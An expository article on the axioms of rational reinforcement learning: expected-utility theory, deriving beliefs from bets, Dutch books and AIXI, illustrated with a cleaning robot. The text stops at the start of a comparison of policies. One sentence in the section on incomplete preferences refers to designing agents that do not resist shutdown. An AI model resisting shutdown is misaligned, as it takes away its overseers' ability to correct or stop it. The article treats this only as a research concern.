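# Axioms for rational reinforcement learning and what they imply for universal agents

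## Agents, rewards and the expected-utility axioms

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents that act, observe what follows and try to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Decision theory, an older subject with roots in economics, statistics and philosophy, studies how preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. Decision theorists usually lay down axioms, such as "whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C", and then prove a representation theorem, which states that choices obeying the axioms can be described as maximising some quantity, most often expected utility. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter combined the two subjects in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011). They asked what an agent must believe if its decisions about rewards are consistent, and they wanted an answer that would cover universal agents, which are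 meant to learn to act well in any environment of a very large class.

"Rational" means only "internally consistent" here. An agent can want strange things, and believe false ones, and still satisfy every axiom.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, usually a number between 0 and 1. Rewards can be very sparse. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

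A history h is the sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every history. An environment ν assigns a probability ν(o, r | h, a) to each observation o and reward r that could follow history h and action a. Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that these probabilities depend only on a current state and the current action. In the theory of universal agents, they can depend on the whole history, so an environment may include a door that opens only if the agent pressed the right button a thousand steps earlier.

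Sunehag and Hutter mention a cleaning robot that gains reward for collecting dust and loses it for falling down the stairs. In a numerical version of this example, the robot chooses at each step between two places to sweep. The middle of the room is nearly clean and gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5. The dusty edge by the stairs gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot falls and gets 0 at that step and every later one, whatever it does.

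To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and an endless sum may be infinite. The standard remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h is then the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V(π, ν, h) = E[ rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + … ]

The expectation E averages over everything that might happen when π acts in ν from that point on. Some papers, such as *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026), multiply the sum by 1 − γ so that values stay between 0 and 1, like the rewards. This rescales all values by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

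With γ = 0.9, always sweeping the middle has the value 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Let V be the value of always sweeping the edge. With probability 0.9 the robot collects 1 and faces the same situation one step later, so V = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9V), which gives V ≈ 4.74. The middle is therefore slightly better. With γ = 0.5, the middle is worth 1 and the edge about 1.64, so changing only γ means the robot should sweep the edge and risk the stairs.

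Choosing the discount factor means choosing how far ahead the agent looks, and no setting is uniquely correct. According to Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ = 0.99999 in effect looks 100,000 steps ahead, and planning that far is hopeless in most domains of any complexity.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

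In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the classical argument for maximising an expected value rather than, say, the worst case or the most likely case. Their argument concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. A policy running in a known environment is a lottery in this sense, and its outcomes are histories.

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", and A ~ B when each is at least as good as the other. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The four vNM axioms, in the form that Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use, apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

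1. Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
3. Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the preference alone.
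4. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p between 0 and 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Somewhere between the best and the worst lies a gamble exactly as good as the thing in the middle.

Transitivity has the best-known defence, the "money pump" argument. Suppose an agent holds A, would trade A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. After making both trades, it will pay a little to trade C back for A, which leaves it where it started with less money. The cycle can be repeated, and the agent loses money each time.

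Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with two coins. Both are weighted the same way and give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, whatever the weighting, because the coins differ only in the fruit. Independence long drew scepticism, and it excludes some attitudes to risk that people have, although it sounds hard to deny in this example.

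Continuity is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it rules out any outcome so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is not worth risking for a better prize. Completeness is the axiom that philosophers give up most readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* questions whether a rational agent must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against helping two more people reach the age of sixty, and reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires this.

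The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to every lottery such that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) = p₁u(h₁) + p₂u(h₂) + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the possible outcomes and p₁, p₂ and so on their probabilities. The second line contains the real result. Completeness and transitivity alone already allow numbers that put a finite set of options in the right order, but averages of such numbers mean nothing. Take two fifty-fifty gambles, one over options numbered 2 and 4, the other over options numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Renumber the top option from 5 to 10, which preserves the order of all four, and the second gamble wins by 5 to 3. Independence and continuity are what fix the distances between the numbers.

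An agent's preferences determine its utilities up to a choice of scale and origin. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4. If u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, then u(Bangkok) must be 4. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4 with 1 added, much as Fahrenheit relates to Celsius. In general, if u represents the preferences, then the only functions that also represent them are those of the form au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. It follows that no outcome has an absolute utility, and that one agent's utilities cannot be compared with another's.

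Rewards can likewise be rescaled by a positive factor and shifted by a constant in the ordinary case where the interaction never stops. If we double every reward of the cleaning robot and add 3 at each step, every policy's value doubles and rises by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume the probabilities are given, which suits roulette better than a robot in an unfamiliar house. Leonard Savage removed this assumption in 1954. In his framework, the agent chooses between acts, and each act leads to a particular outcome in each possible state of the world, with no probabilities attached to the states. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between acts satisfy his axioms behaves as though it had a probability for every state and a utility for every outcome, and always chose the act with the highest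 expected utility. The probabilities and utilities both come from the agent's preferences, and the agent doesn't have to calculate with either. Sunehag and Hutter wrote in 2011 that the decision maker could be a human, a dog, a computer or just a set of rules.

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s derived probabilities more directly, from betting odds. An agent's probability of rain tomorrow is the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Prices for different tickets must be consistent with each other. An agent that would pay 0.6 for the rain ticket and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry will spend 1.2 on a pair that returns 1, losing 0.2 whatever the weather. Sunehag and Hutter describe their theory as a formalisation and extension of this approach.

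Expected utility theory has not described people's choices well. Economists once explained odd-looking choices by assuming unusual beliefs or tastes, but experiments going back to the 1950s and 1960s found choices that this does not explain. Sunehag and Hutter accept this and consider the theory better suited as a norm, or a design principle for artificial agents.

### AIXI

Suppose the robot's camera cannot see whether someone has shut a gate across the stairs. At γ = 0.9, always sweeping the edge is worth 10 if the gate is shut, because the robot cannot fall, and 4.74 if it is open, as before. A Bayesian agent gives each possibility a weight, its prior, and maximises the weighted average. With a weight of 10% on the shut gate, always sweeping the edge is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.74 ≈ 5.26, which is more than the 5 from sweeping the middle of the room. Ten sweeps without a fall raise that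 weight to about 24%. A robot that starts with a weight below about 5% never goes near the stairs, so it never learns whether the gate is shut.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the same idea with every computable environment on the list. It has two parts. The first is a mixture ξ of all the environments ν in the class. Writing eₜ for the observation and reward at step t together,

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ)

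where the sum runs over all ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The second part is the choice of policy:

AIXI = the policy π with the highest value V(π, ξ) before anything has happened

Hutter also gives a one-line formula for the agent that uses programs directly. Each program that reproduces the history so far, when given the agent's actions, has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and all other programs are discarded. The agent then plans to the end of its lifetime, alternately averaging over what it might observe and maximising over what it might do. It needs no separate learning mechanism because it learns by discarding programs that contradict the history.

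Sunehag and Hutter's 2015 paper uses the name AIXI more loosely, for any agent that maximises value in a mixture of countably many environments with any positive weights. This looser sense is the one that matters for the axioms, because the paper's strict rationality axioms lead to agents of this general form but do not specify the weights 2^(−K(ν)).

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal on average. No other agent achieves a higher expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

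AIXI is also incomputable, meaning that no program can output its actions, even with unlimited time and memory. In 2012, Hutter described the simplest version, with a fixed lifetime, as at least "limit-computable", meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though without any signal that it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not even limit-computable with an infinite future and the original definition of value. One obstacle is that determining whether two actions have exactly equal value is harder than estimating either value. The other is that the original definition conditions on the interaction lasting forever. They recovered limit-computability by changing the definition of value and letting the agent choose actions within some small ε of the best. AIXI is therefore an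 ideal to reason about, and Kim and Lee still treat it as a useful model of powerful goal-driven AI.

### Two directions of derivation

Choices depend on both beliefs and goals, so axiomatic theories differ in what they assume and what they derive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume probabilities and derive utilities, while Savage derives both. Sunehag and Hutter reverse von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach by treating rewards as the utilities and deriving the agent's beliefs. Bowling and colleagues instead start from preferences between probability distributions over histories and ask when step-by-step rewards can express those preferences. They examine the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that maximising expected cumulative reward captures everything we mean by goals.

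In the cleaning robot example, the first direction begins after a designer has chosen the numbers 0.5, 1 and 0. If the robot decides consistently across every possible bet about the gate, its decisions reveal how likely it thinks the gate is to be shut. In the second direction, no numbers have been chosen yet. The owner knows only her preferences between whole days of cleaning, including any falls, and it is an open question whether any assignment of rewards to single steps would rank the days as she does.

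## Deriving beliefs from decisions about bets

Suppose someone offers the cleaning robot bets on whether the gate it cannot see is shut. The bet (3, −5) pays 3 if the gate is shut and costs 5 if it is open, and declining the bet pays 0. Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2011 that if the robot responds consistently to every possible bet of this kind, a single probability that the gate is shut explains all its responses. None of their premises is about degrees of belief. The physicist Richard Cox had instead started with rules for degrees of belief, but his theorem turned out to need assumptions that he had not listed.

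### The four axioms

With m possible outcomes, a bet is a list x = (x₁, …, xₘ) of payoffs, which can be positive or negative. An agent can find a bet acceptable, rejectable or both, where "both" means that it does not mind either way. Sunehag and Hutter restated their axioms in 2015 under the name of strict rationality:

1. Completeness: every bet is acceptable or rejectable, or both.
2. Symmetry: x is acceptable exactly when −x, the other side of the same bet, is rejectable.
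3. Closure: if x and y are acceptable, then so is λx + γy for all positive numbers λ and γ.
4. Sure profits: if every payoff in x is positive, then x is acceptable and not rejectable.

Symmetry requires an agent that declines an even bet on the gate, (1, −1), to be willing to take the other side, (−1, 1). It cannot decline both, even if it knows nothing about the gate.

An agent that ignores the size of payoffs shows what closure adds. It finds a bet acceptable if at least as many outcomes have positive payoffs as negative ones, and rejectable if at least as many have negative payoffs as positive ones. This agent satisfies the other three axioms. With three outcomes, though, it accepts the bets (1, 1, −5), (1, −5, 1) and (−5, 1, 1), which together lose 3 whatever happens.

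The 2011 version of the fourth axiom was slightly stronger, because it also required the agent to accept any bet that cannot lose, such as (1, 0). Without that clause, an agent that gives the shut gate probability zero could accept (−1, 0), refuse (1, 0), and still satisfy all four axioms above.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that for every agent satisfying the axioms there is exactly one list of probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, none negative and adding up to 1, such that the agent

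- accepts x, and does not reject it, if p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ > 0;
- rejects x, and does not accept it, if p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ < 0.

The proof is geometric. Think of each bet as a point in m-dimensional space, and let Z be the set of acceptable bets.

1. *Two cones.* Closure makes Z a convex cone: it contains the sum of any two of its points, and the whole ray that runs from the origin through any one of them. By symmetry, the rejectable bets are the mirror image of Z through the origin, −Z, which is also a convex cone. By completeness, the two cones together cover the whole space.
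2. *Z is not everything.* The bet (1, …, 1) is a sure profit, so it is not rejectable. By symmetry, (−1, …, −1) is not acceptable.
3. *The interiors do not overlap.* Suppose a bet x lay inside both cones, with a small ball of other bets around it. Then −x would lie inside both as well, because each cone is the mirror image of the other. Adding −x to every point of the ball around x gives a ball around the origin, and closure puts this ball in Z. Scaling it up would then put every bet in Z, which contradicts step 2.
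4. *A flat boundary.* A standard result, the separating hyperplane theorem, guarantees that a flat surface fits between two open convex sets that do not overlap. With two outcomes this surface is a line, with three a plane. Since both sets are cones with their tip at the origin, it passes through the origin, so it consists of the bets with p₁x₁ + … + pₘxₘ = 0 for some numbers pᵢ that are not all zero. Choose their signs so that the sum is never negative on Z, and hence never positive on −Z. A bet with a positive sum then lies outside −Z, and by completeness it must lie in Z. The cone Z therefore fills its whole side of the boundary.
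5. *The numbers are probabilities.* If p₁ were negative, a bet with an enormous payoff on outcome 1 and a tiny positive payoff on every other outcome would have a negative sum, even though it is a sure profit. So no pᵢ is negative, and dividing them all by their total makes them add up to 1. A second, different list of probabilities would give a different boundary. Some bet would then lie on the positive side of one boundary and the negative side of the other, and the agent cannot both accept it and refuse it.

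Sunehag and Hutter use the Hahn–Banach theorem in step 4. This more general result also covers infinitely many outcomes, where new complications arise.

The proof does not determine how the robot treats bets on the boundary. If the robot's probability for the shut gate is 0.7, the boundary consists of the multiples of (3, −7), which are worth 3 × 0.7 − 7 × 0.3 = 0. One robot might find all of these bets both acceptable and rejectable. Another might accept (3, −7) and refuse (−3, 7), and a third might do the opposite. All three satisfy the axioms with the same probabilities. The first robot is a counterexample to Sunehag and Hutter's remark in the 2015 paper that for a strictly rational agent only the zero bet can be both acceptable and rejectable. This usually makes little difference, since adding a thousandth to each payoff breaks the tie.

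### Reading the probability off the decisions

At probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the bet (3, −5) is worth 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, so the robot accepts it. The bet (1, −3) is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the robot rejects it. Now take an observer who sees only the decisions. A robot with probability p for the shut gate values a bet that wins a or loses b at pa − (1 − p)b. If it accepts, p must be at least b / (a + b), and if it rejects, p can be at most that. A few decisions narrow the range quickly:

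| Bet | Worth to the robot | Decision | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −5) | 0.6 | accept | p is at least 0.625 |
| (1, −3) | −0.2 | reject | p is at most 0.75 |
| (1, −2) | 0.1 | accept | p is at least 0.667 |
| (2, −5) | −0.1 | reject | p is at most 0.714 |
| (4, −9) | 0.1 | accept | p is at least 0.692 |
| (5, −12) | −0.1 | reject | p is at most 0.706 |

An observer who always picks odds in the middle of the remaining range halves that range with each decision, so ten decisions are enough to locate p to within a thousandth. With three outcomes, the possible probabilities form a triangle, and each decision cuts off part of it along a straight line.

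The same decisions also determine how the agent chooses between bets. Sunehag and Hutter count x as better than y if the agent would accept the difference x − y. Offered a choice between (3, −5) and (1, 0), the robot considers the difference, (2, −5), which it rejects, so it takes (1, 0). In general, it picks the bet with the highest expected value.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Suppose a warning light usually comes on when someone shuts the gate. There are now four outcomes, and the robot's decisions about bets on all four give these probabilities:

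| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Gate shut | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gate open | 0.09 | 0.21 |

When a bet's payoffs depend only on the gate, only the row totals matter, 0.7 and 0.3 as before. A called-off bet has a payoff of zero if the light is off. If the light is on, it pays y₁ when the gate is shut and y₂ when the gate is open, so its expected value is 0.63y₁ + 0.09y₂. Dividing this sum by 0.72, the total probability that the light is on, doesn't change its sign, so the robot decides as if the gate were shut with probability 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875 and open with probability 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125. For example, it accepts (1, −6) as a called-off bet but rejects it as an ordinary one.

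Sunehag and Hutter define conditional probability in this way:

Pr(shut | on) = Pr(shut and on) / Pr(on)

Writing Pr(shut and on) as Pr(shut) × Pr(on | shut) then gives Bayes' rule:

Pr(shut | on) = Pr(shut) × Pr(on | shut) / Pr(on) = 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.72 = 0.875

The division requires Pr(on) to be positive. If the robot gives the light no chance of coming on, every bet that is called off when the light is off has expected value zero, so all these bets are ties. The axioms then put almost no constraint on what the robot should believe if the light does come on.

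This rule does not determine how the robot must learn, because the robot makes its called-off bets before it looks at the light, and nothing in the four axioms forces it to keep the same odds afterwards. Ian Hacking first made this point in 1967, according to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*. As long as the new beliefs are themselves probabilities, nobody can use them to build a "Dutch book", a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens.

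A Dutch book is possible if the robot has announced a different plan in advance. Say it plans to lower its probability for the shut gate to 0.6 if the light comes on, while its called-off bets imply 0.875. The philosopher David Lewis devised a strategy against such plans, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. At its present odds, the robot is willing to buy three tickets:

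- for 0.63, a ticket that pays 1 if the light is on and the gate is shut;
- for 0.245, a ticket that pays 0.875 if the light is off;
- for 0.198, a ticket that pays 0.275 if the light is on.

The three tickets cost the robot 1.073 in total. If the light is off, it gets 0.875 back. If the light is on, it collects 0.275 and then sells a ticket on the shut gate for 0.6, the price given by its new odds. Its first ticket covers whatever it owes on the one it sold, so it again ends up with 0.875. It loses 0.198 either way.

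The encyclopedia lists two important limits on this strategy. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that it works only against an agent that has settled beforehand on a plan to deviate from Bayes' rule, so an agent with no plan avoids the loss. The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive, because otherwise an agent that follows Bayes' rule can lose in the same way.

In the paper that introduced the axioms, Sunehag and Hutter simply define learning as conditioning on what the agent has seen. Their companion paper from later that year, *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), instead derives this rule with the help of an extra premise, "time consistency". The premise is that if an agent has predicted a sequence and the next symbol agrees with the prediction, it keeps the rest of the prediction, provided the rewards at stake are the same. From this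 they derive that an observation eliminates the possibilities it contradicts and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged, which is Bayes' rule. They grant that without this premise an agent could later change its mind about its initial beliefs.

### Comparison with von Neumann and Morgenstern, and with Savage

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between two options, while Sunehag and Hutter's concern single bets. To connect the two, we can define x to be at least as good as y if x − y is acceptable. Completeness and symmetry then mean that the agent can compare any two bets, because either x − y or y − x is acceptable.

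Transitivity follows from closure under sums. If x − y and y − z are both acceptable, so is their sum, x − z.

Independence follows from closure under multiples. If we mix x and y with the same third bet z, keeping a share p of the original bet each time, the mixtures differ by p(x − y) because z cancels out. This difference is acceptable exactly when x − y is. Under Savage's counterpart of independence, the "sure-thing principle", only the states where two acts differ should affect the choice between them. It holds because common payoffs also cancel in the subtraction.

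In *Dutch books*, Diecidue and Wakker (2002) argue that treating "f is better than g" as "accept f − g" assumes that adding the same bet to both options never changes the preference between them. That assumption already contains most of what the betting argument is meant to establish. In Sunehag and Hutter's theory, some of the force of independence therefore comes from how preference is defined.

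Continuity has no counterpart among the four axioms, and a robot that breaks ties can violate it. For example, the robot that accepts (3, −7) and refuses (−3, 7) strictly prefers (3, −7) to nothing, and nothing to (−1, −1). Continuity requires some mixture of (3, −7) and (−1, −1) to be exactly as good as nothing. But any mixture containing even a little of (−1, −1) has a negative expected value, so the robot strictly prefers nothing to it. The probabilities still exist, because completeness and closure are enough to make the boundary flat.

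De Finetti's theorem, as Diecidue and Wakker formulate it, fills this gap. They assume that preferences are complete and transitive, and that every bet has a fair price, meaning a sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. They also assume that adding the same bet to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the agent's preference, and that the agent strictly prefers a bet that pays more in every state. These conditions hold exactly when the agent maximises expected value under some probabilities, which are then unique. Fair prices also settle the boundary cases, because every bet with expected value zero has a fair price of zero.

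Savage's system is larger, with seven postulates that Schmeidler and Wakker (1990) summarise in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*. The first requires complete and transitive preferences, and the second is the sure-thing principle. The fifth rules out an agent that is indifferent between everything, as the sure-profits axiom does in Sunehag and Hutter's system. The sixth is a continuity condition that requires infinitely many states of the world. Sunehag and Hutter can use just two, an open gate and a shut one, because their payoffs are already numbers. They measure a probability by varying the payoffs until the agent changes its decision. Savage's outcomes have no numbers attached at the start, so he has to measure probabilities by splitting events into finer and finer pieces.

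By taking utility as given, Sunehag and Hutter assume what Savage states as his third postulate, that the value of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs. A reward of 1 must be worth the same to the robot whether the gate is open or shut. If rewards were worth twice as much to it when the gate is open, the decisions that seemed to reveal a probability of 0.7 for the shut gate would instead reveal about 0.82. The robot would accept the same bets under either description, so its bets cannot show which is correct. Sunehag and Hutter note something similar for agents that face many environments. Maximising expected reward under one set of weights can lead to the same choices as maximising reward relative to the best attainable in each environment under another set. The two criteria begin to lead to different choices once the agent updates its beliefs.

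Taking rewards as utilities also rules out risk aversion about the rewards themselves. A strictly rational agent is indifferent between a certain reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0, apart from how it breaks ties. This is easier to accept for an artificial agent than for a person, because the designer chooses the rewards, though a designer who wants the agent to be cautious has to build that caution into the reward values.

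### Must an agent have a view on every bet?

Sunehag and Hutter describe completeness as part of the setting more than as an assumption, because an agent must do something when offered a bet. This is true of behaviour, but an agent that declines because it has no idea how likely the outcome is will behave, on that occasion, like one that declines because the odds are bad. Under the theorem, its refusal still counts as evidence of a belief.

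The demand covers a huge number of bets that nobody will ever offer. Schmeidler and Wakker illustrate a similar demand in Savage's theory with a small example. With three available acts, four consequences and eight states, the theory requires preferences over 65,536 acts, of which 65,533 are merely conceivable. They call this kind of assumption "heroic".

Sunehag and Hutter concede that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. Someone choosing between two companies that sell equally good pizzas at the same price only has to judge which is more likely to deliver on time. An agent that must be ready for any reward structure needs numerical probabilities, because it has to weigh small differences in lateness against small differences in price at every possible rate of exchange between them. The argument is therefore much stronger for a universal agent than for a thermostat or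 a chess program.

Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans (2012), in *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models*, worked out what remains if an agent may leave bets unresolved. They keep closure for accepted bets and forbid accepting and rejecting the same bet. If accepting a bet would commit the agent to one it has already rejected, it must reject that bet too. Suppose the robot accepts all sure profits and (3, −5), rejects (1, −3), and has no other views. It must then also reject (1, −4). Four times that bet plus the sure gain (1, 1) makes (5, −15), which is five times (1, −3), so accepting (1, −4) would commit the robot to (1, −3), which it has rejected. The bet (1, −2) stays unresolved. The robot's decisions are compatible with any probability between 0.625 and 0.75 for the shut gate, and it need not choose one. Without completeness, the axioms yield a set of probabilities instead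 of a single number. Some proposals for agents that do not resist shutdown rely on such incomplete preferences.

### Adding bets when the payoffs are rewards

Closure under sums has drawn the most criticism. Philosophers call a closely related condition the Package Principle. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it in terms of prices: if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, it ought to pay X + Y for both together.

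Bets for money provide easy counterexamples, in which someone would accept either of two bets alone but not both together. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, imagines having $2 when the bus costs $1 and a cab, which he would prefer, costs $6. He would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows 6, and he would take the same bet on a 5. He would not take both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

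Armendt replies that dollars are the wrong unit because they don't count the walk. Once the payoffs measure everything the agent cares about, the most natural remaining reason to refuse the pair is that losing both bets would be worse than the sum of the two losses. But someone who thinks so should already have objected to doubling the stakes of a single bet, and so to the idea that degrees of belief stay the same whatever the stakes. Armendt admits that this argument covers only pairs worth less than their parts, so it doesn't rule out a pair that is worth more.

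Quaeghebeur and colleagues likewise derive closure from the assumption that payoffs are on a linear utility scale. This assumption holds by design for a reinforcement learning agent, because its value is an expected sum of rewards, so two units of reward count twice as much as one. Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 rules out a thousand copies of a large bet, but this is harmless because closure also allows any bet to be scaled down until its payoffs are within that range.

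Even with linear utility, however, an agent can treat the uncertainty itself in a non-additive way. Diecidue and Wakker study agents whose payoffs are already utilities but whose weight for an outcome depends on whether it is the better or worse one in the bet. Suppose an optimistic robot gives weight 0.55 to whichever state of the gate is better for it and 0.45 to the other. It values both (1, −1.1) and (−1.1, 1) at 0.55 − 0.495 = 0.055, so it accepts both, though together they lose 0.1 for certain. A pessimistic robot with the weights reversed refuses both (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1), though together they would earn it 0.1 for certain.

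People often behave like the pessimist. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black, even if the unknown urn pays slightly more. But betting on both red and black from the same urn guarantees a payoff, so these people give up a larger certain payoff for a smaller one. Diecidue and Wakker regard their theory of such weights mainly as a description of how people choose, not as advice.

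The most important objection for reinforcement learning is that an agent may never hold two such bets at once. The optimistic robot is certain to lose only if someone offers it both sides and it takes both before the gate comes into view. In 2015, Sunehag and Hutter gave this as one reason for loosening the symmetry axiom. Their other reason was that an agent can sometimes learn a bet's payoff only by accepting it.

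## From single bets to policies

In the bets so far, the robot's decision changed what it earned but not whether the gate was shut. When the robot cleans a house, its actions also affect what happens next. It may fall if it sweeps by the stairs, but not if it sweeps the middle of the room. Sunehag and Hutter call such an environment reactive. They picture it as a tree in which the agent's action selects a branch that leads to the next observation.

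### A bet on two outcomes

Suppose the robot has one step left. If it sweeps the edge, it earns 1 for staying up and loses 3 for falling. If it sweeps the middle, it earns 1 for finding dust and 0 for finding none. The two bets concern different events, so the robot cannot compare them outcome by outcome, as it could with two bets on the gate.

Sunehag and Hutter treat the two actions as two separate environments, each with its own outcome. The choice then becomes one bet on the pair of outcomes, which pays the edge's payoff minus the middle's:

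| | Middle has dust | Middle has no dust |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stays up at the edge | 0 | 1 |
| Robot falls at the edge | −4 | −3 |

The robot prefers the edge if it would accept this bet. The existence theorem for single bets supplies a probability rᵢⱼ for each cell, and because every payoff is a difference, the expected value splits in two:

Σ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ − yⱼ) = Σ pᵢxᵢ − Σ qⱼyⱼ

Here x and y are the payoffs of the two actions, pᵢ is the total of row i, and qⱼ is the total of column j. These totals are the robot's probabilities for each outcome given the action, Pr(i | edge) and Pr(j | middle). If the robot assigns probability 0.1 to a fall and 0.5 to dust, the edge is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the middle is worth 0.5, so it sweeps the edge. With more than two actions, the same reasoning works on a list with one outcome for each action.

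Nobody could ever settle this bet, because a robot that sweeps the edge never learns whether it would have found dust in the middle, and no action yields a reward of −4. Most of the construction still works. The robot might think that falls and dusty middles go together, or that they are unrelated, but any table with the same row and column totals gives sweeping the edge the same advantage of 0.1. The axioms therefore only have to cover bets that are differences of this kind. They leave the correlation open, which is appropriate because no observation could reveal it.

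The sure-profits axiom also remains reasonable. It now requires the robot to choose the edge if the edge's worst payoff is higher than the middle's best. Closure is harder to justify because it adds up bets that nobody can settle, but a coin toss provides another argument for it. Suppose the robot prefers the edge under each of two payoff schemes. If it must choose before a coin toss determines which scheme applies, it should still prefer the edge. When payoffs are utilities, this amounts to preferring the edge under the average of the two schemes, and so under their sum.

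The weakest step in Sunehag and Hutter's proof is interpreting "the edge with x is better than the middle with y" as "the edge with x − y is better than the middle with nothing". The robot's reward for sweeping the edge would then depend on dust it never looked for. The split formula above reaches the same result without this step.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, avoids unobserved outcomes. His agents choose an action together with a bet on which effect will follow. For example, someone who has just had a cholesterol test chooses both a diet (the action) and an insurance policy (the bet). Karni also derives probabilities that depend on the action, but he needs more axioms to do so. One requires that the strength of a preference between two sums of money, given some state of health, does not depend on the diet or the test result.

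Neither construction determines what "given the action" means. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) illustrate this with Newcomb's problem in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time. If the agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If it counts only what its choice can cause, and thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Both agents satisfy Sunehag and Hutter's axioms. The sure-profits axiom would require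 taking both boxes only if every result of doing so paid more than every result of taking one, but taking both can pay as little as $1,000 and taking one can pay a million.

### A policy as one choice

Sunehag and Hutter go from one decision to many by letting the agent choose a whole policy before the first step. The policy is treated as a single action, the complete history as its outcome, and the total reward after T steps as its payoff. Game theorists call this the normal form of a problem.

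With two actions and two possible observations at each step, an agent has 2 policies for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. Completeness requires the agent to compare any two of these policies under any payoffs. Sunehag and Hutter therefore wrote in 2015 that the strict axioms suit an agent that can optimise the plan for its entire life.

A two-step example uses the robot that assigns probability 0.7 to the gate being shut, with the same warning light as before. The robot can now see the light only from one corner of the room. Sweeping the corner earns 0.45, and sweeping the middle earns 0.5. Sweeping the edge earns 1 if the gate is shut. If the gate is open, the robot falls, loses 2 and earns nothing afterwards.

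If the robot sees the light on, its probability for the shut gate rises to 0.875. The edge is then worth 0.875 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.625, which beats the middle. If the light is off, the probability falls to 0.25, the edge is worth −1.25, and the middle is better. The light comes on with probability 0.72, so a robot that starts in the corner can expect 0.72 × 0.625 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.59 from its second sweep. The main policies compare as follows:

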